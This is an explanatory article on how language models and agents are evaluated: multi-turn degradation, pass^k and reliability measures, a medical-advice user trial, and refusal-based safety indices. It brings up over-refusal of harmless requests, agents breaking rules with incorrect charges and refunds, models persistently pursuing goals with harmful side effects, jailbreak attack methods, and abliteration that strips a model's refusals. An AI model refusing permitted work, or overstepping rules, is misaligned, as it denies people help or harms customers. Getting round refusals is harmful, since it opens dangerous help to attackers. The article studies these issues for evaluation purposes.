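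The real results look more like the bottom row. Best-case performance was 16% lower in conversations than with full instructions (15% in the paper's opening figure), while the gap between best and worst runs grew by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. With full instructions, better models were also more consistent, but in conversation this advantage mostly disappeared. The gap grew from 49 points to 56 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 13 to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

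These two measures make the loss of ability look small. On a right-or-wrong task, a model gets full marks for its best case if it solves the problem in two runs out of ten. Some of the growth in the gap also follows from the lower average. A model with a 95% chance of solving a problem will usually succeed in nine or ten of its ten runs, so its results vary little. At 60%, it will almost always have several successes and several failures. The gap could have stayed small only if the failures had been concentrated in particular problems. Models therefore became less likely to solve many of the problems, but there were few that they stopped solving altogether.

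That matters to anyone who can recognise a bad answer, because a second attempt has a good chance of succeeding. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one gets only the model's average performance. The researchers advise users to ask the model to gather all their requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new chat.

### Why the models go wrong

Laban and colleagues propose four causes, based on the conversation records. One is that models answer too early and guess the missing details. On coding and arithmetic, conversations in which the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because a conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so a correct first answer is always in the last turn.

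Models also seem to build on their earlier answers when they should start again. Their answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs they wrote over several turns were 27% longer than those they wrote from full instructions. Models also neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of citations were to the last batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third. Longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks, perhaps because they contain more guesses that the model later treats as the user's requirements.

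All of this evidence comes from comparing conversations that happened to go differently, so it can't establish what caused the drop. The researchers also changed the conversations themselves. In one version, the user repeated every piece in a single message at the end. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the same model scored 90.9 when it got the pieces as a list in a new chat. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something in the preceding conversation was still lowering its score. Real users don't know which turn will be the last, so a more realistic version repeated all earlier pieces at every turn. That raised the score only to 65.3. A standing instruction that told the model to expect incomplete requests and allowed it to ask questions raised the score to 60.2.

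Developers can usually make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. When GPT-4o received its instructions all at once, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap between its best and worst runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instructions came over several turns, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, or to 29.7 when the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0. Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same input, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

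*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, that models get lost in multi-turn conversations because what the user wants differs from how the model interprets the request.

### Newer models and the effect of their own replies

In 2026 Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models, including two newer ones. Scores fell by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The newer models lost less, but still a good deal. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because this time Li and colleagues counted only the final answer and ran every model at temperature 0.

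Again, the model that scored highest on full instructions (Grok 4.5) was not the one whose score dropped least (Luna). With only five models, this is weak evidence about rankings in general. A model can also lose more points than its rivals and still score higher than them when the task is given over several turns.

A model's own earlier replies explain part of the drop. When Li and colleagues emptied those replies of content, they recovered 2.7 points of the average 18.6-point drop, only about a seventh. This may understate the effect, because they left the user's messages unchanged. If the user had answered a model's question with just "yes", deleting the question would also have deleted the information in the answer.

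The average effect is small because it combines large gains and large losses. Emptying the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on choosing software commands but lowered them by 13.3 points on coding, where an earlier draft may well be worth keeping. DeepSeek's scores fell by 14.9 points. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, emptying the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Deleting a model's replies would therefore be a poor general remedy, even though some replies do harm.

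To find the harmful replies, the researchers took 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the full instruction and emptied one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result. Chance probably accounts for some of that, because each conversation had about six replies to edit and so about six opportunities to improve, and conversations selected for bad results tend to do better on any rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time.

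### Questions that need a document search

Many chat products search a collection of documents before they answer, so the user's wording can affect both what the search finds and what the model does with it. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up 750 questions that each require several linked facts. They tested ten models with seven search methods and with no search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

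Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. As in the original experiment, best-case performance fell only slightly, by 1.9 points out of 100. The gap between the best and worst runs grew by 47%.

This time, the new wording accounted for the whole average loss. In the control, which put the reworded pieces in one list, scores fell by an average of 5.8 points across the seven search methods. Spreading the pieces over several turns raised them by 0.6. BM25, a traditional method that matches words, lost 11.7 points from the rewording but regained 5.2 in conversation, because it could search again at every turn. Methods that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords were much less sensitive to wording.

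Conversation still caused problems that the average doesn't show. Handa and Azad compared cases in which the system had found all the necessary documents both when given the full question at once and in conversation. The answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower, so the models failed to put together evidence they had.

The best search method, HippoRAG2, lost the most points (6.8) but still finished ahead of the other six. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest of the ten models both on full questions and in conversation, though it lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth on full questions but lost only 0.7 points. Llama-3.3-70B, which had been 5.1 points ahead of Gemma, ended up level with it. A buyer using the full-question scores would have been right to choose Luna, but paying more for Llama than for Gemma would have brought no higher score in conversation.

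### Training models to wait

If a model can solve a problem when it gets all the pieces in a list, but not when it gets them over a conversation, it has the necessary ability and fails to use it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) based a training method on this in *Found in Conversation*. They first trained each model on sample conversations in which it waits, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has everything it needs. They then had the original version of the model answer from the full list, and the version in training answer after the conversation. Training pushed the probabilities that the version in training gave to each word of the final answer towards those of the original version. The model thus learned from its own performance on complete instructions, without a stronger model to copy.

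The researchers measured the share of the gap that training closed:

recovery = (score in conversation after training − score before) / (score with the list before training − score in conversation before training).

On school arithmetic, training helped five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recover 75% to 100% of the accuracy they lost in conversation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with 71.5% before training when it was given the task as a list. Phi-4 recovered about 75% of its loss, rising from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% from the list.

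Learning to wait solved only part of the problem. After the first stage of training alone, Llama-3.1-8B reached 55.6%, closing about 41% of its gap. If answering too early were the only problem, waiting should have closed nearly all of it. Four ways of making models wait without training them, such as adding a rule to the standing instructions, helped little or made matters worse.

With a small amount of further training, the same models improved on database queries and software commands too. Phi-4 rose from 38.5% to 82.2% on database queries. Accuracy on complete arithmetic problems held up for the four larger models, so they hadn't just learned to ask questions whatever the user said. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 60.2% to 52.6% on the listed pieces.

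In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li (2026) tried another remedy, rewarding models both for correct answers and for declining to answer when they lacked information. Performance on the conversation tests rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate declining from 33.5% to 73.4%.

These results suggest that the drop may not be a permanent feature of language models. The ordinary score was also a good guide to what the small models could achieve in conversation after training. But the arithmetic test had only about 100 problems, and its simulated users always supplied every fact eventually. None of the studies so far covers the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know how much of the gap remains in them.

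### Real people asking for medical advice

All of these experiments used simulated users, and real people behave differently. Some may put everything in the first message and so avoid the drop. But Laban and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paid workers, asked to reproduce complete instructions through a chat, gave the whole instruction only 34% of the time. People also change their minds, misunderstand questions and give up. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers some of this by simulating users who revise what they want. Laban and colleagues think their simulation probably underestimates the problem, because its users never go off course and always reveal everything needed. This is plausible, but confirming it would take experiments with real users.

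*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Oxford trial that directly compared real and simulated users. The trial recruited 1,298 people in the UK, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms.

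The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use anything they normally use at home, such as an internet search. Participants read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

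| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | better than people using the models | about the same as people using the models |

People using a language model did no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which means that group named one in no more than about 48% of responses. The comparison with the models alone is a little unfair because the measure counts any correct condition in a list, which favors longer lists, and people named 1.33 conditions on average. But list length can't explain why people did worse with a model than without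 one.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations with participants, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants added symptoms later. This resembles the situation that Laban and colleagues simulated. The models also sometimes failed for other reasons. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

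The remaining loss happened after the model had made a correct suggestion. About half of the people whose conversation included a relevant condition didn't name one in their final answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people named at the end, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The experiments with simulated users had no equivalent of this step, because the software scored the model's answer directly.

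The simulated patients therefore gave too favourable a picture, as Laban and colleagues would expect. They also predicted poorly which scenarios would cause trouble. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one, while real people varied much more. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no detectable relationship with real people's success. The objection that simulated users are artificial is thus correct, but in this trial it was a stronger reason to doubt the simulation's good results than its bad ones.

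The trial was itself somewhat artificial, because participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario and weren't ill or frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms and making the important suggestion stand out. Better exam results wouldn't establish that, however. Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time in that scenario.

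## Agents that succeed on average but not every time

An agent's results can vary even when the task stays the same. Laban and colleagues found a wide gap between the best and worst runs of the same conversation, and agents that use tools vary similarly.

### Two agents that score 80%

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both average 80%. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any given task each time it tries.

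*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and as 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent therefore gets 1. The erratic agent solves each task in 80% of runs, so it gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

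Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, also distinguishes the two agents. With eight attempts, the steady agent scores 80%, because it succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, while the erratic agent scores 0.8^8, or about 17%.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Success in all of eight attempts | 80% | 17% |
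| At least one success in three attempts | 80% | 99% |

If the tasks recur, a user can plan around the steady agent. After trying each task once, the user knows which two the agent can't do and can give those to a person, leaving the other eight to the agent. With the erratic agent, the user can't predict from past results which of the next ten attempts will fail, so someone has to check them all.

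The erratic agent is the better choice when its work is easy to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can run it three times and keep a version that passes, but an airline can't discard a bad attempt after the refunds have been paid.

### From one success to eight in a row

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. In the benchmark, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a company's rules. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. The simulated customer words the request differently each time, so repeating a task also tests whether the agent can handle different wordings.

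To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the c successes. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs are double successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

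GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, averaged 61.2% on 115 tasks for an online shop, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. That result lies between two extremes. Pass^8 would have been only about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, and 61.2% if it had always solved some tasks and always failed the rest.

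Newer agents show the same gap. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents ten times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs.

Two current models can have similar average scores but differ in how often they repeat a success. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus fully solved more tasks at least once (47, compared with 36 for Astra), but Astra fully solved more tasks in all five runs (15, compared with 9 for Opus).

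The leaderboard of CAR-bench, another test of agents, has a similar reversal at the top. GPT-5.2 scores 0.68 on single attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67, but their pass^3 scores are 0.53 and 0.58. Further down, the models rank in nearly the same order on both measures, so here too mainly the narrow single-attempt leads disappear on pass^3.

Repeating the whole benchmark doesn't reveal the problem if researchers look only at the overall score. In the programming test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of the seven models (±0.4 points), but its results on individual tasks varied the most. Good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers also too often report a success rate from a single run.

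### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure more than repeated success. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The researchers measure whether the agent reaches the same outcome, uses the same mix of actions, and takes them in the same order, as well as how much its cost and running time vary.

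Robustness is whether an agent still succeeds when conditions change. The researchers measure it by dividing the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, and they cap the result at 1. They do this for tool faults, changes in data formats and reworded instructions.

Predictability is how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely these ratings match the results, so an agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks it rates 80. Discrimination is the chance that an agent gives a higher rating to a task it solved than to one it failed. This is AUC, the same measure Epic used for its sepsis alarm. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where confidence is scaled from 0 to 1 and the result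 is 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent ran every task five times. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability.

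With only five runs, outcome consistency comes out somewhat too high. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on a task would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because some sets of five runs are, by chance, more one-sided than the agent's true success rate. An earlier version of the formula gave scores that were too low, because it assigned 0 to every task with mixed results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used that version for the outcome consistency range of 30% to 75% they reported in *New Paper*. Readers spotted the mistake in the formula, and the team corrected it.

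### Accuracy and reliability rise together, but not equally

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores for all 15 agents. These are four of them:

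| | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 84% |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 90% |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 96% |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 83% |

Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so accuracy scores predict the order of the reliability scores fairly well. This is the study's best evidence for using accuracy to judge reliability.

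Part of the correlation between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers built the reliability score. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the rise in overall reliability with accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can improve its predictability just by failing less often.

Outcome consistency follows accuracy much less closely. The least accurate agent has a high score, 0.80, because it mostly fails the same tasks each time. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, is right about half the time. This is partly arithmetic too, because an agent with accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy but 0 at 50%.

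How far reliability lags also depends on how progress is measured. The most accurate agent beats the least accurate by 63 points of accuracy but by only 0.16 in reliability. It makes 76% fewer errors and is 52% closer to a perfect reliability score, so reliability still lags, but by less, when progress is measured by how much of the shortfall is removed. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect agents to reach 100% reliability in three years, although a straight-line projection gives that result, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

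Very high accuracy could make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is also consistent. The Princeton team estimates that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% for this to be true in high-stakes autonomous work. None of the 15 agents came close to that on these benchmarks.

Larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Some weak models may also look consistent because they keep failing. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild electronic circuits from experiments, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored similarly across both runs only because their scores were near zero. Pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for consistent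 failure.

### Rewording and broken tools

Twelve of the 15 Princeton agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when their tools failed. When the instructions were reworded, the agents kept between 76% and 96%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle when the same instructions are worded differently.

However, the test of tool faults was rather easy. The software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so an agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle frequent failures.

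For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to search the web for the wrong thing. Some of the losses may come from errors in the rewording, since GPT-4o could have dropped or blurred a detail.

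The wording of instructions also affects whether an agent can repeat a success. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewrites drew on the scripts that graded the tasks, so they probably gave the agents more help than an ordinary user would. Still, the gains suggest that some apparently random failures happen because the agent guesses differently each time about what the user wants.

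Removing randomness from the model's choice of words was a less dependable remedy. It raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one smaller model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Cosmetic changes to the computer environment lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### Confidence that doesn't identify the failures

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if its stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. Calibration, the match between confidence and actual accuracy, has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

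A user who wants to know which answers to check needs more than good calibration. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20% it got wrong. The most accurate agent in the table has this weakness, with a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 it would get by guessing. On τ-bench, confidence helped identify correct results only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly.

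Errors in a benchmark can make agents look more overconfident than they are, because an agent that correctly says it solved a task loses points if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the 24 flawed airline tasks, predictability improved for almost all agents. They measured confidence only by asking the agent itself, which is what ordinary users can do. A separate model trained to spot failures might do better.

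### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The study calculates its safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. One agent on the Princeton tracker broke a rule on about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 on a scale where 1 is the worst, yet its safety score was 0.97. Including that score as a fourth, equally weighted component would have raised the agent's overall reliability from 0.86 to 0.89.

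Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a high average. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit that good scores elsewhere can't offset. The most common violations they found were financial errors, such as incorrect charges and refunds. GPT-4o judged the violations, so the figures also depend on how well it recognises harmful actions.

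The same argument applies to the three dimensions that they do average. Two agents on the tracker have the same overall score of 0.80. One has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and keeps 96% of its accuracy after rewording, while the other has a consistency of 0.69 and keeps 80%. The first might suit a company whose customers phrase things in many different ways, and the second might be better for a process that repeats the same instruction every day. The overall score doesn't help in choosing between them, and the researchers advise users to look at the individual measures.

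*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same measures but does not combine them into one score. It advises setting a minimum level for the results before the test begins, so that nobody can lower it after seeing them.

### Two benchmarks, and when variety helps

GAIA and 26 airline tasks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, and each airline task is worth almost four points. The researchers also connected the models to tools in only one way on each benchmark, and a different way could change the results. While checking GAIA, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a stored file or from websites that had copied the benchmark. They blocked access to both for the final version.

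The gap between occasional and repeated success also appears outside those two benchmarks, in the office and programming tasks above and in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test based on Chinese chess. On that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of single attempts. Given three attempts at each case, it succeeded at least once on 38.7% of cases and all three times on 5.9%. An agent can still be consistent on some kinds of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one of three types of task, meaning it solved each task of that type either all three times or never. The evidence that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy is narrower, because it comes mainly from the Princeton study's two benchmarks.

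Consistency isn't always desirable. Two of the twelve measures compare the actions an agent takes across runs, so an agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time loses points. This makes sense for a bank that has to audit every step, but not for someone using a brainstorming tool to get varied ideas. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving out such measures where variety is useful.

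Variety can also help developers improve a model. An agent that solves a task in only some runs can already produce the solution, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that further training might make it do so more often. In the programming test, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 38 tasks in some runs but not all, compared with 21 for GPT-6 Astra. That gives Opus more solutions to build on, though pass@k can't predict how much training would help.

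## What a refusal rate leaves out

In most of the agent tests, software could check whether the agent had succeeded. It is harder to check whether a reply to a harmful request was safe, so many safety tests count refusals instead. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched the Safety Index, a score built on such counts. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

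### Five tests in one score

The index combines versions of four public tests with one the company wrote itself. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, covers threats to national security and public safety. It has 500 dangerous prompts, often with the purpose disguised, and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them, according to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). CyberSecEval covers help with cyberattacks, and Iris Safety is the third public test. OR-Bench measures over-refusal. In the version that QCRI's *OR Bench* describes, a language model labels each reply to a harmless prompt as accepted or refused, and the score is the share accepted. The company's own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, measures whether refusals hold when users try common ways to get around them.

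Artificial Analysis limited the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right reply is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. It deferred sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and malicious tool calls, in which an agent does harm through its tools, to a later version. The launch article cites recent incidents in which models persistently pursued their goals and caused harmful side effects, but the first version doesn't test for this behavior. Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks.

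### Weighing two kinds of error

The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate and the compliance rate, which is the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. Suppose refusals have 70% of the weight, a figure chosen only for illustration:

index = 0.7 × refusal rate + 0.3 × compliance rate.

Two invented models can then get the same score for opposite reasons:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Index, 70% weight on refusals | Index, 50% weight | Index, 80% weight |
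|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 99% | 75% | 91.8 | 87.0 | 94.2 |
| Permissive model | 90% | 96% | 91.8 | 93.0 | 91.2 |

The permissive model helps with ten times as many harmful requests, while the cautious one refuses more than six times as many harmless ones. Which model looks better depends on how much weight each error gets, and that is a value judgment. An anonymous public chatbot may need the cautious model, but a poison control centre would probably prefer the permissive one.

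The weight also doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests like those in the tests, and 1% of them are harmful. The cautious model gives one harmful answer and refuses 2,475 harmless requests, while the permissive one gives ten harmful answers and refuses 396 harmless requests. The cautious model therefore refuses 231 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it avoids. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the answer would have helped someone build a biological weapon, but not if it contains only information found on the first page of a web search.

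Scale AI faced this trade-off when it trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model from Nvidia, to be safer. The first stage of training cut the model's risk score on FORTRESS from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals of harmless requests. Later stages cut it further, to 15.3, but over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. If the risk score is treated as the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse, those later stages raise the index whenever refusals have more than 45% of the weight.

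Refusing more harmful requests doesn't always lead a model to refuse more harmless ones. Scale AI also trained another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people by traits such as a guessed religion. The model declined 8% of these requests before training and 59% after, and it completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks both times. However, the trained model refused slightly more on a separate over-refusal benchmark, so a test can miss over-refusal if it has the wrong harmless prompts.

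### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Artificial Analysis aims to test models as a motivated attacker would use them. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which an attacker would have to go through, and runs open-weight models without any separate safety filter, because anyone can download them and do the same.

This is a sensible way to measure the risk of misuse, but the index can end up comparing a whole product with a bare model. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks half of the rest. The model scores 80% when tested alone and 90% when tested with the filter. A company that downloads the model and adds the same filter gets 90%, even if the leaderboard shows 80%.

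The index could also rate open-weight models too favorably. Someone who has a model's weights can alter them so that it stops refusing, and a test of the unaltered model doesn't measure that risk. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point discusses this practice, known as abliteration, in an article on terrorist misuse of AI.

### High averages with one low score

Two older collections of tests show how much an average safety score depends on which tests it includes. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, combines five benchmarks. HarmBench and two others consist of harmful or hostile prompts, BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. The other collection, AIR-Bench, measures how often models refuse requests in risk categories taken from regulations and company policies.

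The table uses scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (both 2025), all on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column is calculated from the published scores.

| | HarmBench | Average of the other four HELM Safety tests | HELM Safety average | AIR-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
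| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Grok-4 has a safety average of 0.84 in HELM Safety and 0.40 in the other collection. Four of the five HELM Safety tests barely separate the models, so a model with a poor HarmBench score still gets an average close to the others'. But the two collections rank all six models in the same order, apart from a tie between Gemini and Llama, so either would have served a buyer who wanted only the ranking.

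The name HarmBench can refer to two tests. The original wraps harmful requests in 16 methods of attack, while HELM's version makes the requests directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Grok-4's score of 0.40 is therefore from the easier version. The lab lists HELM's version as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists XSTest as saturated too.

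Two models with similar averages can have different weaknesses. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.03 overall on AIR-Bench, but it is 0.17 ahead on system and operational risks and 0.05 behind on content safety. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) also found that scores differed significantly between subject areas and between models.

### Replies that a refusal label misjudges

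A model that doesn't refuse may still give an attacker nothing useful. Some possible replies to a request for dangerous instructions show the problem:

| Reply | Refusal? | Useful to an attacker? | Useful to someone with a legitimate purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and says nothing more | Yes | No | No |
| Declines, explains why and suggests a safe alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives general safety information without declining | No | Hardly | Yes |
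| Agrees to help, but the instructions are vague or wrong | No | Hardly | No |
| Declines at first, then gives some of the steps | Depends on the grader | Partly | Partly |
| Gives complete, correct instructions | No | Yes | Possibly |

A simple refusal rate counts a response as the same failure whether it gives general safety information, useless instructions or a working recipe. It also gives a bare refusal as much credit as a helpful one. Partial answers are the hardest to score, because a grader who looks for an apology will call them safe, while one who reads to the end may not.

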